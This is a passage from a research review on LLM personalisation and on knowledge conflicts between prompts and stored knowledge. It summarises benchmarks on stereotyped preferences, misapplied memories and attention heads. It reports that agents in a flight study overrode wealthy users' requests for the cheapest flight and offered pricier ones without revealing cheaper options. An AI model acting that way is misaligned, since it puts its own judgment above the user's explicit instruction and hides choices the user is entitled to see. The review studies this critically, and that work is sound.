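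The price cap is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because some of the fall in the gap comes from the narrower price range. Flights under $200 cost at least $91, so the gap can't exceed $109 for any agent that respects the cap, however much the profile affects its choices. The two models with a gap of about $20 under "cheapest" also had little gap left for a cap to reduce.

The cap did not eliminate the gap for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the notable exception and the model that an unambiguous number could have helped most. This doesn't refute the explanation, because an agent could obey the cap and still recommend $190 flights to wealthy users and $110 flights to poor ones. But the cap result supports the explanation least for the model whose gap most needs explaining.

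A simpler explanation also fits these results: the model may interpret "cheapest" correctly, but the profile still weighs against the cheapest option, as in the formula above. A request such as "the lowest fare on the list, even though I could afford more" would help to separate the two explanations. It leaves no room for a relative reading, so the gap should disappear if misreading is the cause and persist if the profile is a competing influence. Priyanshu and colleagues did not try such a request or test system prompts that forbid profiling.

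Under either explanation, the user who wanted a $91 ticket didn't get what they asked for. A model may be even more likely to override "price before rating", because it leaves more to interpret than "cheapest" does. A user who has a figure in mind should therefore probably give it along with the ranking.

### Unusual preferences that the user never stated

If models rely on what a type of person usually wants, they should do worst for people who differ from their type. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern for preferences that users revealed only indirectly. Its benchmark contains long histories of chatbot conversations for 1,000 invented people. For example, someone might ask for help with an email that happens to show what food they like. A later question has four sensible answers, only one of which suits this user.

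Some of the preferences match a stereotype about the user's background, some contradict one, and some are neutral. To check these labels, the researchers had a model guess what kind of person would hold each preference, then compared the guess with the actual user. Six OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and o4-mini, averaged 48.9% accuracy on stereotypical preferences, 41.6% on neutral ones and 33.0% on anti-stereotypical ones. Random guessing among four answers would be right 25% of the time, so the models got some useful information from the conversations even for anti-stereotypical preferences.

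Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on what is common in the population rather than on the individual. This is plausible, but the experiment tests inferred preferences. A model that picks the wrong answer may have missed the clue in the email, leaving it with no better evidence than the stereotype. When a user says "price before rating", the model doesn't have to infer the preference. The 16-point difference between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical preferences therefore shows how much a stereotype can help or hurt when the model has to guess, but it is weak evidence of whether a stereotype would override a plain statement.

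An inferred profile can also mix in other people's preferences. On the same benchmark, models were right only 17.5% of the time when they had to tell other people's preferences apart from the user's own. If someone asks an assistant to polish a friend's message about luxury hotels, the model could wrongly infer that the user likes luxury hotels.

A result in *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) seems to show the opposite. The study gave 12 models three facts about a user and six personal tasks, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home. Another model then judged whether each claim in the answers had any support in the three facts. Of the 150 users, one third fitted a stereotype, one third defied one (such as a kindergarten teacher who lifts weights in competitions), and one third did neither. For all 12 models, unsupported claims were least common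 for the users who defied a stereotype.

| Type of preference or user | Correct answers in Jiang and colleagues | Unsupported claims in *The Personalization Mirage* |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypical | 48.9% | 44.8% |
| Neutral | 41.6% | 43.9% |
| Counter to the stereotype | 33.0% | 37.0% |

The two columns measure different things, but both may reflect a habit of guessing from stereotypes. Many of these guesses will be right for a typical user, which raises the score in the first column. In the second column, a guess counts as unsupported even if it is true, because the user never said it. A typical user also gives the model more to guess from. The model can fill in a modern flat and indie music for a software engineer who climbs rocks, but the weightlifting teacher fits no common stereotype.

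The breakdown of the errors is consistent with this. Claims based on a stereotype made up 12.7% of all claims for stereotypical users and 7.6% for those who defied the stereotype. This gap accounts for about two thirds of the difference in errors between the groups, and the rest came from claims with no basis.

The second column shows that an unusual preference seems to make models assume slightly less about the rest of a user's life, but more than a third of the claims about these users were still unsupported. The rate also varied by task, from 27.0% for the birthday gift to 57.8% for the user's home. Choosing a gift is the closest of the six tasks to shopping, and the model could use a stated hobby there, so it had less need to invent details.

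### Stereotypes against a stated identity

Neither benchmark has users state something that the stereotype contradicts. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) does test this, although its users state their identity rather than a preference. In one example, a user introduces himself as a man and then asks about hobbies such as clothing design, which people associate with women. The study used thousands of such conversations about age, gender, race and social class, each with six rounds of questions after the introduction. It tested three small open models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

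They first checked conversations on neutral topics, in which the models mostly retained the identity the user had stated. They then compared these with conversations whose topics suggested a different group. They used linear probes, as Tsvilodub and colleagues did on the flight models, to estimate which group each model had encoded internally.

A stated identity usually reduced the effect of the stereotypes but did not always remove it. Gemma was the most affected. For non-binary users, white users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, its probe indicated the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in 24% to 39%. Llama was less affected, but its probe still indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

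The models' answers were less affected than the probes. When users asked direct questions such as "What is my gender?", the models rarely named the stereotyped group. When users asked for something that depended on gender without mentioning it, such as advice or a story, Gemma named the stereotyped gender 8 to 26 percentage points more often than after neutral topics. The other two models showed no consistent increase.

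Testers therefore have another reason to judge a model by its bookings rather than by whether it can repeat the ranking.

Neplenbroek and colleagues could also restore the stated identity by adding the probe's direction for that group to the model's internal activity. The stated group then became the model's most likely answer in more than 77% of conversations, although adding too much of the direction produced answers that contained only the group's name. This method requires knowing which group to steer towards. When the user had stated no identity, steering towards "no information" did not stop the models from mentioning the stereotyped group.

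A ranking may be harder to override than a fact about the user, such as an identity, because it is an instruction about a task and developers train models to follow instructions. Gemma's figures are therefore not estimates of how often a profile overrides a ranking. The closest evidence for that is still the request for the cheapest flight.

### Reasons to depart from the literal ranking

A good human travel agent would sometimes depart from the literal reading of a user's ranking, which this report has so far treated as correct. The user may have made a slip, such as typing "rating before price" in a message that otherwise complains about hotel costs. The words may be ambiguous, since "price first" could mean that price strictly outranks everything else or only that it carries the most weight. Or the user may have meant the ranking for a different occasion, as when someone who always books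 the cheapest room for themselves is now booking one for their parents' anniversary.

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give a formula for this kind of judgement. They start from the observation, which goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, that people say as little as they can and expect the listener to fill in the rest. An assistant should therefore ask how likely the user would have been to choose these words for each thing they might mean:

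P(*i* | *m*, *q*) ∝ P(*q* | *i*, *m*) × P(*i* | *m*)

Here, *i* is a possible intention, *q* is the request (not the profile weight above), and *m* is what the assistant has stored about the user. The second-to-last factor is how likely someone with that intention would be to say *q*, and the last is how likely the intention was before the user spoke.

An explicit statement can overcome a strong profile because few people state a preference they don't hold. Suppose the assistant's profile of a wealthy user suggests only a 10% chance that they want the cheaper of two hotels, and the user then says "price before rating". Assume that people who want the cheaper hotel say this half the time, and that people who want the higher-rated one say it by mistake 1% of the time. The chance that the user wants the cheaper hotel then rises from 10% to about 85%, because (0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90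 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85.

To justify choosing hotel B, the assistant would have to assume that users often say "price before rating" without meaning it. If 10% of those who want the better room said so anyway, the second product would be 0.09 and the chance of hotel A only 36%. The argument for overriding a stated ranking therefore depends much more on how carelessly people speak than on how rich the user is. A model that assumes wealthy people don't really mean "cheapest" is making this assumption, and *Et Tu, Brute?* contains no evidence for it because its users were synthetic.

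### Applying a preference where it does not belong

The third reason, that a preference doesn't apply to the present request, has much better experimental support. The experiments also show that models make the opposite mistake from Gemini's and follow a preference they should have set aside.

Feng and colleagues tested this with a benchmark called RPEval. Each item pairs a request with a remembered preference, and the model must classify the preference as one to ignore, one to use alongside general suggestions, or one that should dominate the answer. For example, a user who loves music with a strong beat asks for something to fall asleep to. The prompt explicitly told models to judge whether each memory applied. The table shows the models' accuracy for each correct classification.

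| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

The models were much better at using a preference than at ignoring one. Feng and colleagues add that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but four models from three developers are weak evidence for a trend, and the smallest model did worst.

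They also built a method from their formula. It lists the possible intentions, has the model predict how a user with each one would have phrased the request, and favours the intention whose predicted phrasing is closest to the real one. When the prompt contained several preferences, the model judged all of them correctly in 24% of cases with this method, compared with 7% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

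*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested newer models with a stricter design. Each of its 1,227 pairs of situations keeps the user's preference and request the same, but the preference should guide the answer in only one situation of each pair. In one pair, the user refuses any coffee that isn't single-origin and poured by hand, and asks what to buy at a market. They have plenty of credit on their wristband in the first situation, but only enough for the self-service urn in the second.

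When models chose among four ready-made replies, the best of the eight, Claude Opus 5, got both situations right in 66.4% of pairs. When models wrote their own replies, both were appropriate in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the scored pairs, depending on the model. They applied the preference in both situations in 71.0% to 92.0% of those pairs. In the coffee example, Claude Opus 5 picked the house coffee from the list, but when it wrote its own reply, it told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

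A stricter prompt explaining that a preference can be true but not apply helped only somewhat. GPT-6 Astra showed the clearest improvement but still applied the preference in both situations in 54% of pairs. Filtering memories by topic would not help. A classifier given only the preference and the request marked the preference as usable in both situations in 99.4% of pairs, since a coffee preference is relevant to any question about coffee.

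In both the flight experiment and these results, models used information about the user that should not have affected the answer, although the findings seem to contradict each other. In the flight experiment, one model used the user's wealth and gave too little weight to what the user asked for. In these results, nearly all the models gave too much weight to an old preference. Feng and colleagues found that models tend to repeat and amplify words and styles already in the prompt, which may explain both errors. If so, a profile and a remembered preference gain influence simply by being in the prompt.

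In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose questions on which a model ought to stay neutral and supplied a profile that included a preference for one side. When they reversed that preference, 94.8% of the responses moved to the opposite side. A written preference can evidently determine an answer even when it shouldn't, which makes it less likely that models neglect rankings because they give preferences too little weight in general.

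Instructing a model to "pay more attention to the user's preferences" is therefore risky. It might prevent some reversion to defaults, but it could also give more weight to outdated or irrelevant preferences. A ranking the user states for the present task should count for more than anything in memory, and a test should distinguish the two. The mistakes in PairPref involve remembered preferences, so they don't justify discounting a ranking the user has just given.

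### Asking, flagging and substituting

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) outlines how the company wants its models to behave. A companion article, *Our approach to the Model Spec*, explains that models should follow applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users even when some people would disagree with the result. OpenAI cites human autonomy as a reason, and does not want models to decide which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society. That argument is about much larger questions than hotels, but a model that books hotel B because most guests would regret hotel A has made a similar decision on the user's behalf.

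OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026 and made faithfulness to human intent its foundation. According to the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models should serve what people value, within limits set by OpenAI and subject to human oversight, and should treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Instructions are thus evidence of what the user wants, as they are in Feng and colleagues' formula. The word "ordinarily" allows for slips and for rankings that belong to another occasion. But if the instruction is the clearest signal, an inference from a tax email is a weaker one, and signs of wealth in an inbox would not be enough to justify choosing a $336 ticket for a user who asked for the cheapest.

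A model that doubts the user meant a ranking literally can ask, or it can follow the ranking and mention what the user may have overlooked. For the user who puts price first, it might write, "Hotel A is the cheapest at $90, but its rating is only 3.6. Hotel B has a 4.6 and costs $140." The user then gets what they asked for and can correct the ranking in a few words if it was a mistake.

Whether asking or flagging is better depends on how much a mistake would cost. In the example with the wealthy user, the literal reading had a 15% chance of being wrong. If the wrong room is worth $50 less to the user, acting on that reading costs $7.50 on average, so asking is worthwhile if answering is less trouble to the user than losing $7.50. Flagging is usually even less trouble when the user will see the recommendation before paying. An agent that completes a non-refundable booking on its own has more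 reason to ask first, because the user can't correct a mistake before paying. Asking is unnecessary if both readings lead to the same hotel.

Clarifying questions take time, and they can also treat users unequally. If the assistant questions "price before rating" only when the user seems rich, wealthy users have to defend a clear instruction that it would accept from poor users. The assistant should therefore ask because of something in the request, such as a contradiction, and not because of the user's profile alone.

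The agents in the flight experiment rarely did any of this. Priyanshu and colleagues found that when wealthy users asked for the cheapest option, models seldom mentioned weighing cost against anything else, and usually offered the more expensive flight without revealing that a cheaper one was available. This is the worst of the possible responses, because a user who sees five flights can't tell that someone else would have seen a different list.

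A model can also drop options before it applies the user's ranking. Wang and colleagues collected models' answers to open-ended requests for advice, marked which ones would be useful to each of 50 invented users, and measured how many of those a model included. GPT-5.4 included 87.4% of the useful options with no information about the user and 34.2% with a profile. The omissions varied with the user's gender, age and physical health. Some of that loss is intended, because a shorter, more focused list is part of what people want from personalised advice. But a user who says "price before rating" won't get the cheapest hotel if the model leaves it off the list.

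Having the model first consider whether it needed the profile restored few of the missing options. For GPT-5.4-mini with both a profile and past conversations, the share of useful options rose from 39.1% to 45.4%, compared with 86.5% when the model had neither. The same step worked much better against irrelevant remarks about the user, which are easier to notice and delete. Flagging has a similar limitation, because a model can tell the user about a cheaper hotel only if it has considered that hotel.

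## What happens when a prompt contradicts a model's stored knowledge

A model that books hotel B by default draws on *parametric knowledge*, the information that training stored in its weights, including what people usually like. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the prompt supports one answer and parametric knowledge supports another. Researchers have mostly studied such conflicts with facts, such as which city is a country's capital. They find the model's default answer, contradict it in the prompt and check which answer the model gives. A test of rankings that contradict a model's defaults has the same structure, but the results for facts may not fully carry over to preferences, because a user's ranking differs from a fact in several ways.

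### The standard experiment

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the most careful version of the procedure in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*. They ask, for example, who the chief scientist of Google DeepMind is.

1. The researchers ask the model without giving it any documents. It answers "Demis Hassabis" and writes a supporting passage about his career.
2. They replace the answer with another of the same kind, such as Jeff Dean, and have ChatGPT write a passage in which Dean holds the post.
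3. Another model checks that each passage really supports its answer.
4. They show the tested model its own passage about Hassabis and ask again. If the answer changes, the model was never sure of it, and they drop the question.
5. They show the model the passage about Dean and have it choose between Hassabis, Dean and "uncertain".

The usual measure is the memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = remembered answers / (remembered answers + answers from the prompt)

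If a model keeps its remembered answer to 20 questions out of 100, adopts the prompt's answer to 60 and is uncertain about the other 20, the ratio is 20/80, or 25%. In the hotel test, the first step corresponds to measuring the default without a ranking, and the ratio to the reversion rate.

### Swapped names and coherent passages

Early results seemed to contradict each other. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question and replaced the answer with another name. A passage about the First World War then said that the United States had declared war on Taiwan, but when asked whom the US fought, the model still answered "Germany". They counted only questions the model had answered correctly with the original passage. Models trained on Natural Questions, a standard set of questions, went back to the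 original answer in up to 20% of cases, and models trained on a set of questions about news articles did so in up to 75%.

Xie and colleagues got a very different result with ChatGPT and GPT-4, which nearly always followed a well-written false passage when it was the only passage in the prompt. The table gives the memorisation ratio for different mixtures of passages, on questions about people, places and works.

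| Passages for the remembered answer | Passages against it | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% |

The researchers conclude that models stick to their remembered answers once they see some support for them. The evidence for this is better for GPT-4 than for ChatGPT. With one passage on each side, a model with no memory would choose each answer half the time, but ChatGPT chose its remembered answer only 43.0% of the time. GPT-4 kept its remembered answer about half the time even when opposing passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one, and about 80% of the time for the most popular topics with one passage on each side. But GPT-4 had written the supporting passages and ChatGPT the opposing ones, so GPT-4 may have kept its answers partly because it favored text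 in its own style.

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from how coherent the passages were. When Xie and colleagues tried the name-swapping method on the models they were testing, the models often kept their stored answers. In one example, the edited text called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, a clue to the original answer, and ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, found the same effect of coherence on a larger scale. They tested 31 models, first with a single false sentence and then with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) that elaborated on it. The passage made every model more likely to give the prompt's answer than the single sentence did, by 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19.

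Training was part of the reason these models ignored the passage. Longpre and colleagues used versions of T5, an older Google model, that they had trained further on the question sets, so some of the "remembered" answers were ones the model had practised on the same or similar questions. Models also ignored passages more when their training passages had contained the right answer less often. When the researchers added examples with swapped names to the training set, the memorisation ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%.

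A longer passage can make a model follow a false statement more often without being more convincing. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between a false statement about a capital and the question, Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, followed the false statement 93% of the time instead of 29%. In newer model families, the same filler often had the opposite effect.

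All these experiments contradicted the model with a falsehood. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2024) instead used real documents to correct a model's mistakes. For example, a model might answer that Nikola Tesla caught malaria in 1873 and then be given a biographical passage with the correct disease, cholera. Llama2-7B kept its wrong answer in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases, depending on the question set, and the larger Mixtral-8x7B did so in 0.1% to 6.2%. About a fifth of the new answers were also wrong, so the models didn't always read the passage correctly even when they dropped their original answer.

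Few errors remained, but a model was more likely to keep its wrong answer when that answer also appeared in the document. This suggests that models may have trouble following a user's preferences when booking hotels, because the hotel a model would choose by default is always on the list.

### Instructions about which source to use

The user's instructions matter more than the passage. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked five recent models 450 questions, such as who directed a film, with a one-sentence false statement in the prompt. In another condition, the model had already answered the question earlier in the conversation, and the prompt then presented the false statement as a "new source" that disagreed. For 100 of the questions, he also told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might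 contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | False statement alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
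| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The last two columns exclude responses that gave neither answer. DeepSeek gave neither answer about a quarter of the time, so the cases outside its 53.4% are not all ones where it kept its own answer.

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed because they mixed three situations. A model may see only a passage, it may also have its own answer to consider, or the task may tell it which source to use. He expects the quality of the passage to matter most in the first situation and how well the model knows the fact to matter most in the second. The second claim has good support. After giving its own answer, GPT-5.5 accepted the false statement for 94.6% of obscure subjects but only 71.0% of famous ones. Llama's figures were 84.6% and 53.8%, while Gemini's hardly differed between the two groups.

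He did not test the claim about quality, because all his statements were of one kind. The near-total acceptance in the first column also shows that several current models don't need a persuasive passage. But the models often had little reason to trust their memory, because without a document they answered only 40% to 62% of these questions correctly.

A stated ranking is more like the instructions in the last two columns than the false statement. "Price before rating" and "use only the document" both specify what should determine the model's answer. If models treat a ranking like those instructions, they should nearly always follow it.

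*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested five open models and GPT-5.2 on five tasks that all involved the same conflict between a model's stored knowledge and a passage in the prompt. In one example, a model's stored answer is that most people in the village of Kodimunai work in fishing, while the passage says that many work in fields such as IT, medicine and trading. Three of the tasks asked the model to copy the relevant sentence, answer from the passage alone, or answer from its own knowledge alone. The other two asked it to report both views. The table shows scores on the first three tasks for Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model.

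| Task | Passage agrees with the model | Plausible contradiction | Implausible contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the relevant sentence | 78.4 | 79.5 | 81.2 |
| Answer from the passage alone | 87.4 | 70.2 | 41.6 |
| Answer from its own knowledge alone | 76.7 | 25.7 | 48.4 |

The conflict did not harm copying, but it lowered accuracy whenever the model had to work out an answer. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. Implausible contradictions lowered its accuracy by about 31 points when it had to answer from the passage alone, and a plausible contradiction lowered it from 89.2% to 33.7% when it had to rely on its own knowledge. The pattern may not hold equally well for every model. In a further test that varied the strength of the instruction, Mistral-7B answered from the passage better when the passage contradicted its knowledge than when the two agreed.

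Differences between the tasks may explain why GPT-5.2 struggled to answer from a passage when Jeripity Venkata found that similar models always followed the prompt. Jeripity Venkata's false statements gave the answer in almost the same words as the question, so a model could copy it. Sun and colleagues used longer passages, made some contradictions deliberately absurd, and had the model explain itself before picking from four options, one of which was the answer from its stored knowledge. Choosing a hotel by a ranking is more like Sun and colleagues' task, because the model has to work out the answer and its default is among the options.

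Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mark answers against a key, but it sometimes rejected answers for being false or dangerous in reality even though they matched the key. On 50 examples, its agreement with human markers was 0.79, measured by Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.90 between the humans. A model that marks hotel bookings might similarly count the 3.6-rated room as a mistake. Testers can avoid this by using ordinary code to compute the right choice from the ranking.

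### Reasoning from a premise that contradicts memory

Some questions require a model to set aside one stored fact and keep using others. One example is "If Paris were in Italy, which country would the Eiffel Tower be in?" To answer "Italy", the model has to combine the false premise with the stored fact that the tower is in Paris. It will answer "France" if it ignores the premise, and it can't answer if it sets aside all its stored facts.

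Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?* with yes-or-no questions about causes. They asked the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked about a further consequence. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives approximate results for GPT-4o and GPT-5 (Thinking) without extra training.

| Premise | Example | Accuracy |
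|---|---|---|
| Agrees with stored knowledge | Heavy rain causes flooding. Does it damage infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables. Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts stored knowledge | Heavy rain makes deserts expand. Does it help cacti grow? | about 50% |

Irrelevant premises did little harm, and GPT-5 ignored them almost perfectly. The difficulty arose only when the model had to use a premise that contradicted its knowledge. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step did not solve this. Further training on 160 examples raised its accuracy on new premises to about 90% but barely helped with contradictory ones.

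The questions may account for some of the errors. A model that answers "no" about the cacti might have ignored the premise, but it might also have reasoned that heavy rain would rot them wherever the desert's edge lies. A language model generated the chains of events, and the prompts asked whether one event "logically" causes another, which leaves much open to interpretation. The result shows that contradictory premises cause serious trouble, but 50% is probably not a fair measure of how often models reject them.

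A second experiment avoids this problem. Yamin and colleagues trained small models from scratch on an invented world of entities and relations, where every question had a definite answer. They then trained the models on questions with false premises, a third of which were irrelevant to the question. The models soon learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned, but never learned to recognise when it was irrelevant. They did easily learn a new answer format that involved no conflict.

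When the researchers included such questions in the original training instead, accuracy approached 100% even on the hardest kind. A small model can therefore learn to override one fact and keep the rest, but adding the skill later is difficult. The researchers suggest that commercial models make the opposite error, relying too much on memory, because developers train them to be factually accurate. They did not test that explanation.

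Some preference rankings require a model to use part of its stored knowledge and ignore the rest. Suppose a user puts quiet before everything else, and the list gives only each hotel's name and street. The model has to use what it knows about which streets are noisy and ignore what it knows about which hotels people like, even though it may have learned both from the same reviews. Ranking price before rating is easier in this respect because the prompt contains every number the model needs.

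### Heads that favour the prompt or memory

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer contains *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier words to the position where the model predicts the next one. Several studies have looked for heads that determine whether the model follows the prompt or its stored knowledge when the two conflict.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, gave models prompts stating that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital. To find out which answer each head favoured, they calculated how much it added to the score of each city:

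head's effect = (*h* × *W*) · (*u*<sub>London</sub> − *u*<sub>Warsaw</sub>)

Here *h* is the head's output, and *W* is the matrix that converts it into the form the rest of the network uses. The model uses the vectors *u* to compute each word's score. The result is positive if the head pushes the model towards London, the prompt's answer, and negative if it pushes the model towards Warsaw, the stored answer.

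The researchers calculated this for all 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B, using 200 examples. Some heads consistently pushed the model towards the prompt's answer and others towards the remembered one, so they called these in-context heads and memory heads. They then multiplied part of one memory head's computation by −0.7, which made it push against the remembered answer. The model then gave the prompt's answer 88% of the time and the remembered one 4%, across nearly 63,000 combinations of country and false capital. Making the model favour the remembered answer was harder.

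This calculation measures only a head's direct contribution. In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested cause and effect more directly, using a method called path patching. They ran a model on a prompt with a false capital, and again with that capital blanked out. Then they repeated the first run with one head's output replaced by its output from the second, so any change in the answer's probability had to come from that head. Across eight models, the average share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 50.3% to 88.8% when they switched off the heads that worked against the prompt. When they instead switched off the heads that worked against memory, the share taken from memory rose from 49.7% to 93.7%.

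Their work also suggests why models favour the answer they have memorised when a prompt contains both answers. When one line of the prompt gave the true capital and the next gave a false one, GPT-2 XL chose the true capital 97.6% of the time. Blocking the flow of information between words showed that the model no longer recalled the capital from its weights and instead copied it from the line that stated it. Its stored knowledge seems to have determined which line it copied. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, so this is only a possible explanation for GPT-4's behaviour.

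The division of heads into two kinds did not hold up well. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, examined the four heads in Gemma-2b whose removal most affected the prompt's answer when the prompt contained a single false sentence. When they replaced the sentence with a coherent paragraph making the same false claim, removal had the opposite effect for two of the four heads. Removing one of them shifted the probability of the prompt's answer by 13 percentage points with the sentence and by 17 points in the opposite direction with the paragraph. A head's role therefore depends on what earlier layers pass to it.

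Interventions on attention heads can also cancel each other out. Li and colleagues tried to make the same model return to the true answer after a misleading paragraph. Removing the most useful head raised that answer's probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. They got better results when they chose only heads that had the same effect in every kind of conflict, recorded those heads' outputs in one run, and added scaled copies of the outputs in a second run.

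Small differences in wording can decide whether a model relies on the prompt or its memory, even without any change to the network. Fouilhé and colleagues found that rephrasing the question, for instance by starting it with "Of course", could change how often a model relied on memory by 80 points or more. Larger models generally relied on memory more, but further training after the initial stage had inconsistent effects, reducing the use of memory in Qwen3 models and increasing it in the instruction-following versions of Ministral. Whether a model or a head favours the prompt is therefore not fixed, which is another reason to test a ranking in several phrasings.

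### From facts to preferences

These experiments did not test preferences, so what follows are predictions about contrary rankings, not findings.

Users are normally the authority on what they want, whereas a passage about the world can be false. For example, Llama resisted the false statement that John Farrow directed *Breaking Bad*. There is good reason to doubt that statement, because Farrow died decades before the series was made. There is no comparable reason to doubt that a user cares most about price. The user's statement doesn't even contradict the model's stored knowledge, because "most people prefer hotel B" and "this user should get hotel A" can both be true. This leads to the prediction that models will accept a contrary ranking more readily than an equally unusual false fact, and will rarely dispute the ranking when asked what the user wants.

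If models resist implausible preferences as they resist implausible claims, the effect should be clearest when a user reverses a usual preference. Models should fail more often when asked for a badly rated hotel than when asked to put price before rating. A sentence of explanation, such as "I'm writing about badly run hotels", should help by making the request plausible, as a coherent passage does for a false fact. Instructions that reverse a familiar rule offer a related test.

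The second difference makes a user's ranking harder to follow. A model can copy "London" from the prompt, but it can't copy "hotel A" from "price before rating". It has to apply the ranking to options the user may never have seen. Sun and colleagues found that conflict left copying intact but harmed tasks that required more work. If rankings follow the same pattern, models should repeat a contrary ranking almost perfectly but still revert to their defaults in some of their choices. Gemma 2 9B could restate preferences that its flight recommendations hardly reflected, which is consistent with this prediction. A user who ranks the hotels themselves ("A, then C, then B") should see fewer reversions than one who ranks price and rating, because the model can copy the first user's answer. Strengthening the heads that copy false capitals should likewise help a model repeat a ranking more than it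 helps the model apply it.

A list of hotels has to include the model's default, usually with some reasons to choose it, whereas a passage about Jeff Dean need not mention Hassabis. A booking is therefore more like the experiments in which a model saw support for both answers. One prediction is that models will revert to hotel B more often when its listing contains enthusiastic reviews as well as its rating, even though the ranking makes the reviews irrelevant. If so, models would follow contrary rankings less often than their near-perfect acceptance of false statements shown alone suggests.

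Jeripity Venkata found that models held on to famous facts more than obscure ones, but mostly after they had already given an answer. If default preferences behave the same way, a model should revert to its default more often when a user says that price comes first only after the model has recommended hotel B than when the user states that ranking at the start. The difference should be largest when the default is strong.

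The first two differences point in opposite directions, so a test has to separate them. The following design would do that, using questions of this kind in each cell.

| | Answer is in the prompt | Answer has to be worked out |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "Paris is in Italy." Which country is Paris in? | "Paris is in Italy." Which country is the Eiffel Tower in? |
| Preference | "I prefer hotel A to hotel B." Which hotel does the user prefer? | "Price comes before rating." Which hotel should the user get? |

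If doubt about the prompt is the main cause of reversion, errors should cluster in the top row. If the main cause is difficulty applying the prompt, they should cluster in the right-hand column. The tester would also need a version of each question in which the prompt agrees with the model's default, to compare the two error rates within each cell. Otherwise, a model that is bad at two-step questions in general would look like one that reverts to its defaults.

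## Instructions that reverse a familiar rule or habit

A reporter who needs a badly run hotel is harder for a model to serve than a traveller who puts price first. The model can help the traveller by changing only how much price and ratings each count, while keeping what it has learned about which prices and ratings people like. To help the reporter, it has to go against what it has learned and treat a 3.6 rating as better than a 4.6 in every comparison.

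A model that follows half of a reversal can do worse than one that ignores it. Suppose the reporter says "a low rating comes before everything else", and the model puts rating first but still prefers a high one. The invented model from the test results would then pick hotel B, the higher-rated one, 97% of the time, compared with 84% if it ignored the reporter or was given no ranking. The traveller's ranking doesn't carry this risk, because any extra weight on price moves the model towards hotel A. If a model picks hotel B more often after a user asks for a low-rated hotel, it has probably given rating more weight without reversing its preference for high ratings.

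*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023) reports errors of this kind. Models had to judge which of two answers better followed an instruction, and some instructions began with a negation that made the unhelpful answer the right one. In their written reasoning, the models often skipped the negation, explained accurately why the other answer was more helpful, and chose that answer.

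### Flipped labels and unfamiliar arithmetic

In 2023, two groups tested how models of the time handled reversals of familiar rules. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the meaning of labels. A prompt might contain 32 film reviews, with every favourable one marked "negative" and every unfavourable one marked "positive", followed by a new review that praises the acting. A model following the examples should answer "negative". The researchers scored answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the flipped ones perfectly would score close to 0%.

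The average score of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5% across several tasks. Small models' scores hardly changed and often stayed above 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that models become able to override familiar meanings as they get larger.

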